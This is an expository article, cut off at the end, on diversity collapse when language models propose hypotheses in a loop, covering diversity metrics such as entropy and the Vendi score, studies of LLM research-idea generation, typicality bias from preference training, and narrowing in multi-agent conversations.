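# Diversity collapse when language models search for hypotheses in a loop

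## How a hypothesis search loop works and how its diversity is measured

In a hypothesis search loop, a language model proposes a hypothesis, something tests it, and the model uses the result to propose the next one. Researchers use such loops to improve training code, to generate research ideas, to explain what single neurons in a network respond to, and to look for failures or hidden behaviours in other models. A loop can run for hundreds of rounds with little human attention.

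Loops of this kind often repeat themselves. A run may start with many kinds of proposal and end with variations on one or two. This is called diversity collapse, a fall in the number of different kinds of hypothesis that the model proposes. Papers also use the terms mode collapse, entropy collapse and semantic collapse. It matters most when people draw conclusions from what a run failed to find. For example, if 200 of 300 proposals were the same idea, the run's failure to find a better training recipe is weak evidence that none exists.

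### The parts of the loop

Suppose an agent, meaning a language model that can edit files and run commands, is asked to speed up the training of a small language model. Each attempt runs for five minutes on one processor and is judged by the small model's final prediction error, with lower being better. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a program of this sort, autoresearch, in 2026. According to an industry analyst's summary reported in Fortune (2026), its design has one file that the agent may change, one metric to improve, and a fixed time limit for each experiment.

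*Autoresearch*, by programmerraja, lists the steps that the agent repeats in each round. The agent reads its instructions, thinks of a change (say, making the network ten layers deep), edits the training script, runs it and reads the score from the log. If the score improved, the agent writes "keep" in a results file and the edit stays. If not, it restores the old script and writes "discard".

The proposer is the language model that generates the hypotheses. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as drawing a description d and a code change ρ from a distribution π(· | P, h), where P is the current training script and h is a summary of past attempts. Including h turns plain sampling into a loop. It lets the proposer avoid what has failed, but it also fills the proposer's input with past examples, which can make the next proposal more like them.

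The evaluator scores each proposal. Here it is a training run followed by a measurement on text the small model has not seen. In other loops it may be a benchmark, the response of a model under test, or another language model acting as judge. The loop then applies a rule to choose what to keep. In He and colleagues' formulation, it typically keeps an edit only if the edit improves the metric by more than a noise threshold ε, because small differences between runs can come from chance.

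Some loops add an archive, a store of past proposals that the loop uses to pick starting points or reject near-repeats. The proposer receives the record as information and may ignore it, but the loop applies a mechanical rule based on the archive. Basic autoresearch has only the record and a single current script, so each new edit builds on the last surviving one. He and colleagues add an archive of the last 200 accepted edit descriptions and reject any candidate too close to one of them.

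The proposer itself can also be altered. Raising the temperature, a sampling setting, makes the model's word choices more random. Reinforcement learning, a form of training, adjusts the model's weights so that outputs that earned high scores become more likely. The basic loop involves no such training, so the proposer in round 300 is the same model as in round 1, with a longer history as input.

### Collapse, fixation and justified convergence

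Diversity collapse is a property of a whole run. If most of the agent's proposals adjust the same setting, the run has narrowed, regardless of what happened in any single round.

Fixation means staying with an early hypothesis within one investigation and failing to consider or test rivals. For example, an agent has fixated if it first guesses that data loading is slowing the training, then tries one data-loading fix after another and never times anything else.

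A number game from a 1960 psychology experiment by Peter Wason illustrates how the loop works, and *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts it for language models. The player is told that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a hidden rule, and tries to find the rule by proposing other triples and learning whether each one fits. A player who guesses "even numbers rising by two" can test 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 1-2-3, which doesn't. If the real rule is "any rising numbers", both triples get a yes, but only the yes to 1-2-3 refutes the guess. Jhaveri and colleagues call tests like 8-10-12 compatible and tests like 1-2-3 incompatible. They take a low ratio of incompatible to compatible tests as a sign of confirmation bias, although a compatible test can also refute a guess when the real rule is narrower than the guess.

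Choosing weak tests is only one way to hold on to a guess. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes three failures in agents that search documents: the agent doesn't retrieve the opposing evidence, retrieves it but doesn't open it, or opens it and still gives the wrong answer.

Collapse and fixation can occur separately. If fifty investigations each fixated on a different first guess, the set would still look varied. Collapse without fixation could occur if fifty investigations, each started from scratch, all opened with the same guess, tested it fairly and dropped it.

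Proposals may also grow alike because the search has found the answer, which is justified convergence. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* that the right amount of sameness depends on the task. A question about the largest Spanish-speaking country has one correct answer, so any variety in the answers is error. Asking how many divisors 196 has also allows only one answer, but the methods of reaching it may usefully differ. A request to design a comfortable room that uses little energy has many good answers. Likewise, if a badly chosen setting really is slowing the small model's training, a competent engineer would make repeated proposals about that setting. The paper by He and colleagues allows for this possibility by noting that concentration "might be benign".

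No diversity measure can distinguish justified convergence from collapse, because the number of kinds of proposal falls in both cases. Telling them apart requires checking whether the gains hold on data that the loop never optimised against, and whether the abandoned kinds of proposal were tested fairly before they disappeared.

Model collapse is a different phenomenon with a similar name. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, define it as a process in which the output of one generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. The models first lose rare cases and later converge on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original data. In the simplest version, the cause is sampling. A sentence that turns up once in a million sentences will probably be missing from a sample of half a million, and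 a model that exactly reproduces the frequencies in that sample will never generate it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, count eight definitions of model collapse across 28 papers, and one of these definitions is also called "mode collapse".

All eight concern models trained on model-generated data. The training-speed agent is different because its proposer never learns from its own output. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, using "semantic collapse" for a narrowing that doesn't require retraining. A loop that applies reinforcement learning to its own proposer is a less clear case, because the model does learn from its own proposals, though the evaluator's scores determine which ones are reinforced.

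### Measuring diversity on ten proposals

The ten invented proposals below illustrate the measures. They are written in the style of the edits that He and colleagues print and listed in the order the agent makes them. Several concern the learning rate, or step size, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. The learning rate usually rises to a peak during a warm-up period and then decays.

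| No. | Proposal | Setting it changes | Broad kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replace LayerNorm with cheaper RMSNorm | Normalisation layers | Architecture |
| 2 | Double context length, halve batches | Text length and batch size | Data |
| 3 | Add light dropout between layers | Dropout | Regularisation |
| 4 | Compute attention in 16-bit arithmetic | Number format | Numerical |
| 5 | Lengthen warm-up to 240 steps | Warm-up | Learning rate |
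| 6 | Raise peak learning rate slightly | Peak rate | Learning rate |
| 7 | Start with a gentler ramp | Warm-up | Learning rate |
| 8 | Stretch decay over 950 iterations | Decay | Learning rate |
| 9 | Cap step size marginally lower | Peak rate | Learning rate |
| 10 | Reach full speed somewhat sooner | Warm-up | Learning rate |

Surface diversity is variation in wording or lines of code, regardless of meaning. A common measure divides the number of distinct words by the total number of words. The ten proposals contain 50 words, and only "with" occurs twice, so the score is 49/50, or 0.98. No word repeats within the first five proposals or within the last five, so both groups score 1.0, even though the last five all adjust the learning rate. For code, He and colleagues compare edits character by character, which also fails to detect when differently written edits share the same idea.

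Semantic diversity is variation in what the proposals mean or try to do. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) uses an established division of diversity into variety (how many kinds there are), balance (how evenly the items are spread across them) and disparity (how different the kinds are from each other).

**Share of duplicates.** Most semantic measures start from text embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. Real values depend on the embedding model, but this example assumes that two proposals about the same setting score 0.9, two about different learning-rate settings score 0.7, and any other pair scores 0.2. A proposal counts as a duplicate if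 its similarity to any earlier one exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, proposals 7, 9 and 10 are duplicates (30% of the list). At 0.6, proposals 6 to 10 are duplicates (50%). At 0.95, there are no duplicates.

The **number of clusters** measures variety by counting groups of proposals that lie close together. If every pair above the threshold goes into the same group, the ten proposals form seven clusters at 0.8 and five at 0.6. The count also depends on the minimum group size. With a minimum of five, the 0.6 threshold gives a single cluster, made up of the six learning-rate proposals, and leaves the other four unassigned. Old clusters remain in the data during a long run, so He and colleagues count only those that gained a member recently.

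**Shannon entropy.** Entropy measures how evenly the proposals spread over a set of categories. If p is the share of proposals in a category, then

H = −Σ p log p,

with the sum running over all categories. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and exp(H) gives the effective number of kinds: the number of equally common kinds that would have the same entropy. (With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and the conversion is 2 to the power H.) The broad kinds in the table have shares of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. That gives H = 1.23 nats and exp(H) = 3.4. There are five kinds on the list, but the weight of one of them makes it about as diverse as a list with three or four equally common ones. When all the proposals fall into one category, H is 0 and the effective number is 1.

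**Vendi score.** Entropy treats any two categories as equally different, so a warm-up edit differs from a decay edit as much as from a change of architecture. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, use the similarities themselves. For n proposals, put all the pairwise similarities into an n × n table K, with 1s on the diagonal, and take the eigenvalues λ of K/n. Provided the similarity function meets a technical condition (it must be positive semidefinite), the eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they can stand in for the category shares:

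Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ).

The score is n when the proposals have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. For two proposals with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. With the similarities assumed above, two warm-up edits count as 1.2 kinds, a warm-up edit and a decay edit as 1.5, and two unrelated edits as nearly 2. The exponential of entropy belongs to a family of ecological indices, the Hill numbers, which are computed from known categories and don't account for similarity. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the whole family to items with known similarities but no known categories.

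Comparing the two halves of the list shows how the measures reflect the same narrowing. An item in the second half counts as a duplicate if it repeats anything earlier on the list.

| Measure | Proposals 1–5 | Proposals 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct words ÷ all words | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Share of duplicates, threshold 0.8 | 0% | 60% |
| Share of duplicates, threshold 0.6 | 0% | 100% |
| Clusters, threshold 0.8 | 5 | 3 |
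| Clusters, threshold 0.6 | 5 | 1 |
| exp(H), by broad kind | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| exp(H), by setting changed | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Vendi score | 4.7 | 2.1 |

The second half has collapsed completely if proposals are grouped by broad kind, has lost about two-fifths of its effective kinds if they are grouped by the setting each one changes, and has not collapsed at all if every new value counts as a new kind. The Vendi score needs neither a threshold nor categories, but it depends just as much on the similarity function. An embedding model that responds to writing style would give a different score from one that responds to topic.

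The right categories depend on what the search is for, much as Jain and colleagues tie meaningful difference to the task. An engineer who already knows that the learning rate is the problem will want fine categories, which separate warm-up from decay. Broad categories are more useful to an engineer who wants any speed-up at all. It is safer to fix the categories before looking at the run, because categories chosen afterwards can make diversity appear to collapse when it hasn't, or hide a real collapse. He and colleagues took their categories from the logs of other systems and fixed them before starting their own experiments.

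## Four thousand research ideas from one model

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) mainly tested whether a language model could propose research ideas as good as those of specialists, but they also made an early measurement of how often a model repeats its ideas. They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each, and 79 researchers reviewed those ideas and the model's without knowing which were which. The average reviewer scored the model's ideas 0.94 points higher for novelty on a ten-point scale. To get those ideas, the model had produced thousands of candidates, most of which were repeats.

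### Two hundred out of four thousand

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, wrote 4,000 short "seed ideas" on each of seven topics, such as reducing social bias or measuring a model's uncertainty. Each idea had to be a new way of prompting language models. The prompt contained six example ideas summarised from published papers, the titles of all the ideas so far, and an instruction to avoid repeating them. In half of the calls, Si and colleagues also added ten papers picked at random from the 20 most relevant ones to increase variety. No evaluator tested the ideas as they were generated.

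An idea counted as a duplicate if its cosine similarity to any earlier idea on the same topic was above 0.8. About 200 of the 4,000 ideas (5%) were not duplicates.

Averaged over the topics, the share of new ideas in each batch kept falling as the run went on, while the total number of non-duplicates rose and then flattened out. Late in the run, further sampling added almost no new ideas, which is a problem for anyone who plans to generate many ideas and keep the best.

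The falling curve doesn't show that the model itself narrowed during the run. Suppose a proposer picks each idea at random from a fixed list of 200. Its first pick is always new, but once 100 of the ideas have appeared, half of its picks are repeats. The share of new ideas falls although the proposer hasn't changed. (The rate of repeats does carry information about how many ideas remain unseen.)

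The figure of 200 also depends on the similarity threshold, which Si and colleagues chose by inspecting pairs of ideas. Two of the pairs they print show how rough it is. "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting" both ask a model to consider several answers at once and estimate its uncertainty from how much they differ. Their similarity is 0.77, so they count as two ideas. "Fractal Uncertainty Decomposition" and "Semantic Fractal Decomposition" both split a question into nested parts and combine the confidence in each part. Their similarity is 0.81, so they count as one idea. Many readers would treat each pair as a single idea, which would put the true number of distinct ideas below 200.

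The number of distinct ideas could also be well above 200. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity between pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. They used a different embedding model from Si and colleagues, so the numbers don't carry over directly. But the seed ideas shared a topic, a template and six examples, which all raise similarity. Errors also accumulate, because the rule compares each idea with all its predecessors. If only one in a thousand pairs of different ideas wrongly passed the threshold, and the comparisons were independent, an idea that differed from all 2,000 of its predecessors would still have an 86% chance of counting as a duplicate.

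The study also used only one model and essentially one prompt. The added papers varied, but the template and the six examples stayed the same, and other examples might have led to a different set of 200 ideas. The two curves can't show whether the growing list of titles reduced or increased the repetition.

### Human and model ideas from the same papers

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, July 2026) compares language models' research ideas with human ones. It starts from 11,683 published papers, about half from machine-learning conferences and half from *Nature Communications*, a journal that covers the natural sciences. For each paper, a language model extracted the central idea and identified the earlier papers, six on average, that had most directly shaped it. Nine models then each proposed one new idea after receiving the titles and abstracts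 of those earlier papers, so each human idea has nine model counterparts based on the same prior work.

Chen and colleagues classified each idea by the reason for doing the study and by its method. The possible reasons were a puzzle, a missing explanation, assumptions that are too narrow, missing evidence, separate lines of work to connect, a risk of failure, and a shortage of resources. The possible methods were synthesis of earlier work, extension to new conditions, making something more robust, formal derivation, systematic measurement, building a system, and optimisation. GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, assigned the labels, and two of the authors checked its work on 150 papers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with the model was 0.84 for the reasons and 0.81 for the methods.

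| | Human ideas | Nine models (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge as the reason, all papers | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Bridge, machine learning | 14.0% | 58.7–82.3% |
| Bridge, natural sciences | 10.2% | 24.3–54.2% |
| Synthesis as the method, all papers | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Synthesis, machine learning | 6.6% | 35.5–59.9% |
| Synthesis, natural sciences | 3.4% | 8.8–19.5% |
| Effective number of reasons, out of 7 | 6.1 | 2.9–4.4 |
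| Effective number of methods, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.1–5.5 |

The last two rows convert the paper's entropy figures into effective numbers of kinds. All nine models lean towards bridges and synthesis in both fields, though much less in the natural sciences. The models are also narrower in their reasons than in their methods. To match the human distribution, a model would have to change the reason in 35% to 52% of its ideas and the method in 21% to 39%.

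The typical model idea integrates a popular technique with something related. Chen and colleagues reduced each idea to one sentence and found that the main verb was "integrate" in 34% of the ideas from the two models they examined and 2% of the human ones. Human authors more often replaced a faulty component (9% of their ideas, against 1% of the models') or separated two mechanisms that others had confused.

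The original prompt asked the models to "synthesize" the research gap, which could have encouraged bridges. Chen and colleagues therefore tried a more neutral wording on two models. The number of bridge ideas fell from 5,807 to 5,247 for Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, and rose from 6,094 to 6,368 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both models produced more bridges when given summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts. Extended reasoning also raised the share of bridges, from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

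The design still favours the human side in some respects. The human ideas come from papers that survived experiments and peer review, while the models' ideas are first proposals. The human authors could also draw on failed attempts and conversations with colleagues, whereas a model given only six abstracts may well try to connect them, however the prompt is worded. The comparison shows that models working from a reading list cover a narrower range than published science, but a researcher with only the same list and ten minutes might be narrow too.

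Because each model gave one idea per reading list, the study also can't show how often a model repeats itself on a single problem. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (Shen, Druckmann and Zou, 2026) gives figures on this, based on a pool of 150 proposed solutions per biomedical problem from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Solutions generated from a plain request had a Vendi score of 5.8, so the 150 were about as varied as six unrelated ones. The repetition that Si and colleagues found in 2024 still occurs in newer models.

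### Preference training as a cause

Developers first train a base model to predict text and then tune it on human preferences. Raters score or compare answers, and a reward model learns to predict their judgements. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that this process reduces diversity because raters favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They base this hypothesis on findings in psychology that people like what they have seen before and more readily believe what is easy to read.

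Their model splits the reward for an answer y to a prompt x into two parts:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x).

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives to the answer, which serves as a measure of familiarity. The weight α is the strength of the bias. (The full equation also has a noise term that is the same for all answers to a prompt and so has no effect.) The tuning maximises the average reward minus β times the distance from the base model. This problem has a known solution, in which the tuned model's probabilities are proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). Putting the biased reward into it turns the familiarity term into an extra factor of π_ref raised to the power α/β, so that

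π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

If several answers are equally useful, the exponential factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. Among those answers, the tuned distribution is the original one raised to the power γ, and any positive bias makes γ greater than 1.

Suppose that four research ideas are equally good and that the base model proposes them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Let γ be 3, which means that α is twice β. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.064, 0.027, 0.008 and 0.001, and dividing by their sum, 0.1, gives the new probabilities 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01. The effective number of ideas drops from 3.6 to 2.4. The fourth idea now turns up once in a hundred proposals instead of once in ten, although it is as good as the others.

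To test whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters gave higher helpfulness scores to the answers that were more probable under a base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

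This is good evidence for a preference, but equally correct answers may still differ in usefulness. A more probable answer may be clearer, and raters may have been rewarding clarity. The estimate also doesn't give a value of γ for a real model, because it uses the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. The derivation shows that typicality bias is enough to narrow a model's output, but how much of the repetition in the 4,000 ideas came from it is unknown.

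Common prompting conventions may also suppress diversity, according to Yun, An and colleagues (2025) in *The Price of Format*. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) examines prompts for which a model should choose evenly among several options. More than 94% of calls gave the same option, which the paper traces to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. On some prompts, the gap between the options' raw scores was over 14 nats, equivalent to odds of more than a million to one. Raising the temperature to 2 would halve the gap, but the odds would still be about 1,100 to one. Reinforcement learning on the results of experiments removes the raters, but it too can concentrate probability on whatever scored well.

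### Similar answers from different models

Using several models may add less variety than expected. Base models are trained on much the same text, so they probably give high probability to many of the same ideas, and preference training would then increase the overlap. Two models that each follow the first set of probabilities in the example would independently produce the same idea 30% of the time, compared with 49% for the second set.

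Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts based on real users' requests. The average similarity among one model's answers to the same prompt was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models in Alibaba's Qwen family produced an identical motto for a self-help page. The cause is unclear, but Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data or training on text that other models wrote.

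The averages between models are weaker evidence than they seem, since different ideas on the same prompt already score about 0.7. Labelling the content of the answers gives better evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models, most of them newer, for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. In answers from 43 of the models that Jiang and colleagues had tested, the share was 90.2%. The models agree strongly, but people have also long favoured this metaphor, and neither study includes a human sample for comparison.

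Chen and colleagues compared ideas from two models with a human idea. Given the same earlier papers, the ideas from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an average similarity of 0.83. The human idea scored 0.72 against Qwen3-8B and 0.78 against DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Some of the difference may come from a style the models share, but it suggests that a second model adds less variety to a search than a second researcher would.

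### Remedies that change only the request

The simplest remedy is to ask the model not to repeat itself, which Si and colleagues did. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which asks for several answers at once along with their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. They argue that a tuned model gives the most typical response to any request, which is a stock joke if the request is for one joke but a varied set if it is for a distribution. In their test, direct requests for the name of a US state kept returning a few states, such as California and Texas. The verbalized probabilities came close to how often each name appears in a large body of training text.

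In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct requests, and human evaluation scores rose by 25.7%. Zhang and colleagues also used it to generate practice data for mathematics, which improved models' performance on maths tasks. This improvement is the best sign that the extra variety is useful, because the test did not depend on anyone's taste. They name hypothesis generation as a possible application.

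The probabilities may not matter. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with a plain request to list all the answers to simple questions. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers, the plain list reached coverage of 92.8%. Adding probabilities to the same request lowered this to 87.2%, and the original verbalized sampling prompt reached 77.6%. With a small Llama model, the three figures were much closer. Zhang and colleagues found that their method beat plain lists in creative writing, so the better prompt may depend on the task. Someone who wants more hypotheses from a model should probably try a plain list first.

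More varied text doesn't always contain more ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, an embedding-based measure of how many directions the answers vary in rose from 44 to 120. But when a language model sorted the same answers by core idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The most common idea made up a somewhat smaller share of the answers, but many more answers were impossible to classify.

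Shen and colleagues change the request more thoroughly by using analogies from distant fields. The model first lists the objects in a problem and the relations between them, and finds a problem in another field with the same relations. For instance, a capsule that releases a cancer drug into tissue resembles an underground tank that leaks a chemical into groundwater. Next, the model looks for a solution in the other field, in this case software that predicts how pollution spreads, and applies it to the original problem.

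The Vendi score for 150 analogy-based solutions was about 16, compared with 5.8 for a plain request and 8.3 for a request to look in other fields without building an analogy. A language model judged 50% to 69% of the analogy-based solutions novel, depending on which model had proposed them, compared with 2% to 9% for the plain request. Human judges found the analogy-based solution more novel in 78% of comparisons with solutions from the "other fields" request, and considered 67% of the analogy-based solutions reasonable.

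Shen and colleagues then built one promising solution for each of four biomedical problems. The model's solution for predicting how cells respond to drugs used an analogy with consumers who respond differently to economic policy, and borrowed a statistical method that treats a population as a mixture of groups. Combined with an existing predictor, it cut the error in the predicted spread of responses from 1.65 to 0.13, while the accuracy of the predicted average stayed about the same. For detecting communication between cells, a method from radio engineering scored best on one of two measures. A third method, which scores positions in a DNA-like sequence the way chess programs score squares, improved on a simple model in most tests and set records on two of six datasets. The fourth solution, for signals between brain regions, roughly matched the published method.

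Analogies can therefore lead to ideas that work, but there is no such evidence for verbalized sampling in research. The four successes were selected, however, so they don't give a success rate, and Shen and colleagues did not build solutions from the plain requests for comparison. Analogies might produce more useful ideas per attempt, or only more unusual ones. They may also fail to reduce one kind of narrowness. Each analogy connects two separate fields, so many of these solutions would probably count as bridges in the classification by Chen and colleagues, and models already propose bridges too often.

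## Language models in conversation with no outside evidence

The run of 4,000 research ideas did not show whether seeing its own earlier output narrows what a model proposes next. Removing the evaluator isolates this effect, because the model then receives only text that it or another model has written, with no test results or new facts from outside.

### Three copies of a model for 1,000 rounds

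Kong and colleagues put three instances of the same model into a shared conversation. They gave each instance a name and told it in the prompt that it existed in an infinite space without rules and could take any action. There was no topic, task or reward. In each round, the instances wrote in random order, and a referee model determined who received each message. Each instance saw the latest rounds and older passages retrieved by searching its past messages. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, each completed three runs of 1,000 rounds. Including shorter runs, the study covers ten models and 73 conditions.

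To track changes in meaning, Kong and colleagues embedded the text of each block of ten rounds and measured its cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) from the first block. The distance rose early in the run and then levelled off, averaging only 0.192 over the last 500 rounds. Two newer models rated how similar 200 pairs of passages were in meaning, without seeing the distances, and their ratings mostly agreed with the embeddings.

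The vocabulary kept growing, but much of this growth would be expected even if words were drawn at random. After 500 rounds, the runs had used 3,572 different words on average, compared with 3,382 for random draws with the same word frequencies.

A small distance from the start means that a run stayed in one area, but it doesn't show whether the range of ideas shrank. Two other measures track the range directly. The Vendi score of ten short passages fell very slightly, from 7.2 in the first third of a run to 7.0 in the last third. Diversity fell more under a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together and doesn't use embeddings. The effective number of topics in a ten-round stretch dropped from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100. The conversations were already narrow at the beginning and became narrower.

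*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) describes a more visible breakdown in a closed conversation, in which an agent kept sending the same safe-seeming template regardless of the content of the messages it received.

### Comparison with Reddit discussions

To check whether long conversations between people also stay close to where they began, Kong and colleagues measured how far each comment in 2,000 Reddit threads was from the first one. By the 92nd message, the average distance was 0.75 on Reddit and 0.46 in the models' conversations. The gap was already there at the second message (0.69 against 0.28), so most of it did not come from gradual narrowing. Some of the gap came from differences in message length, and adjusting for length reduced the average gap from 0.33 to between 0.21 and 0.25.

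In a closer comparison, groups of three instances discussed the same six questions as Reddit users, and all the discussions were cut to 20,000 tokens. The average distance from the opening was 0.51 for people and 0.37 for the models. In a stretch of 20 passages, the human text was about as varied as 11 unrelated passages, and the models' text was about as varied as five. Variety rose slightly over the course of the human threads and fell slightly over the conversations of all four models tested.

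Still, a Reddit thread involves many strangers, and many of them answer the original question from their own experience. Most of the difference remained after adjusting for the number of contributors, but a statistical adjustment can't replace a human group of the same size. Three people talking to each other for days would be a fairer comparison, but the study didn't include such a group.

### Thirteen attempts to restore diversity

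Kong and colleagues then tried 13 interventions, mostly in runs of 200 rounds with three runs per model.

| Part changed | Interventions | Effect on semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of words | Temperature from 0 to 2; replies of up to 1,500 tokens instead of 200; a penalty on words that lead back to recent messages | No reliable gain; the penalty halved the distance between runs |
| Memory | No long-term memory; retrieval that favours varied memories | No reliable gain; runs became more alike in some models |
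| Prompt | Six alternatives, including orders to change the subject and detailed personas | No reliable gain; a structured brainstorm kept two models closer to their starting point |
| Participants | One, five or ten instances; three different models together; two other conversation frameworks | No reliable gain |
| The model itself | "Uncensored" models; steering away from agreement; reinforcement learning for diversity | Only reinforcement learning moved the runs apart |
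| Outside text | Unrelated passages every 30 rounds | Brief shifts, then a return |

Changing the temperature gives the clearest example of surface diversity rising while semantic diversity falls. Raising it from 0 to 2 increased the vocabulary about 36-fold in Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, and 21-fold in GPT-4-mini. Phi-4's distance from its starting point fell from 0.15 to 0.02, and the distance between its runs from 0.45 to 0.02. At temperature 2, however, the models often wrote incoherent fragments. Moderate temperatures generally gave the largest distances within a run, and Kong and colleagues decline to conclude that higher temperatures reduce diversity in general.

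The reinforcement learning test rewarded Qwen-7B for messages that differed from recent messages, from those at the start of the run, and from those written by the other instances. The distance between runs rose by 0.26, but only because each run degenerated into different nonsense. One run repeated variants of "next step" in English and Chinese, and another kept returning to the word "mathematical".

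Nonsense therefore scored very low on diversity in the temperature test and very high in this one. This is probably because different jumbles of random fragments get similar embeddings, whereas a run that repeats a phrase gets a distinctive one. The scores are hard to interpret without also reading the transcripts.

The other null results are less conclusive than the number of interventions suggests. Three runs per condition can reveal only large effects, so some of these methods may work. When prompted to treat their memories as a list of subjects to avoid, all four models tested moved farther from the start, by 0.02 to 0.09, but none of these increases was statistically significant. Moving Phi-4 to AutoGen, another conversation framework, raised its distance by an estimated 0.20, which is more than the average distance in the long runs, but this increase was not statistically significant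 either.

Another limitation is that, outside the structured brainstorm, the models had no problem to solve and so no particular reason to move on. The brainstorm gave them a research task, with one role for criticising ideas and another for keeping separate lines of thought alive. It had some of the lowest scores, but a conversation that starts and stays on AI research will naturally score lower than one that can go to any topic. The unrelated passages don't show how evidence would affect the conversations either, because they had no bearing on anything the models had proposed.

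### Self-conditioning as a cause

Kong and colleagues propose self-conditioning as the explanation. Whatever dominates the conversation so far is more likely to appear in the next message, which makes it even more dominant, while rare words and ideas drop out. This doesn't require several participants, since a single instance that received only its own past messages levelled off in much the same way.

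A compression test supports the idea. A file-compression program shortens text by finding repeats, so a passage compresses better if it resembles the text before it. Late passages compressed better when they followed their own run's history than when they followed another run's history from the same model, and this advantage grew during the run. The model's general habits would not produce that pattern, because both histories share them.

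The evidence on disappearing words is weaker. Of the most common words early in a run, 92% were still in use in the last ten of 200 rounds, compared with 17% of the rarest. But if a word appears once in the first 40 rounds and the model keeps using it at that rate, it has only about a 22% chance of appearing in the last ten. Most rare words would therefore seem to disappear even without any narrowing.

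Kong and colleagues also looked for the mechanism inside a model. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that determine which earlier words it draws on when it predicts the next one. Some, called induction heads, find earlier occurrences of the current word and make the word that followed it more likely to come next. If "space" has usually followed "shared" in a conversation, these heads make the model more likely to predict "space" the next time "shared" appears.

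The test replayed transcripts through Llama-3-8B and examined 759 places where a word had one usual continuation and some less common ones. The four strongest induction heads gave 21% of their attention to earlier places where the usual continuation had followed, and 13% to comparable places with a different continuation. This difference grew slightly over the conversation. On average, the model's raw score was 3.9 nats higher for the usual continuation than for the less common ones, equivalent to odds of about 50 to 1. The usual continuation was the model's top prediction in 61% of cases.

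These results show that a model has mechanisms for self-conditioning, but not that those mechanisms cause the narrowing, because nobody disabled the heads to see whether the conversations would then stay varied. Also, any good predictor of text should predict the usual continuation. One of the interventions fits the explanation poorly, since removing long-term memory made GPT-4-mini's runs more alike even though it left less history to reinforce.

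The study tested two other explanations and did not find support for either. One was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever is speaking. Kong and colleagues altered Llama-3-8B's internal activity, which cut its bias towards agreement by 58%. The model then avoided a plain yes even when asked whether 2 + 2 = 4, but its conversations were no more diverse. The other explanation was safety training, but two community models with relaxed refusals also lost diversity in conversation. Neither test rules out preference training as a contributor, since a model can stop refusing requests and still favour familiar text. A base model, which has had no preference training, would have been a better test.

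### A chain of learners returns to its prior

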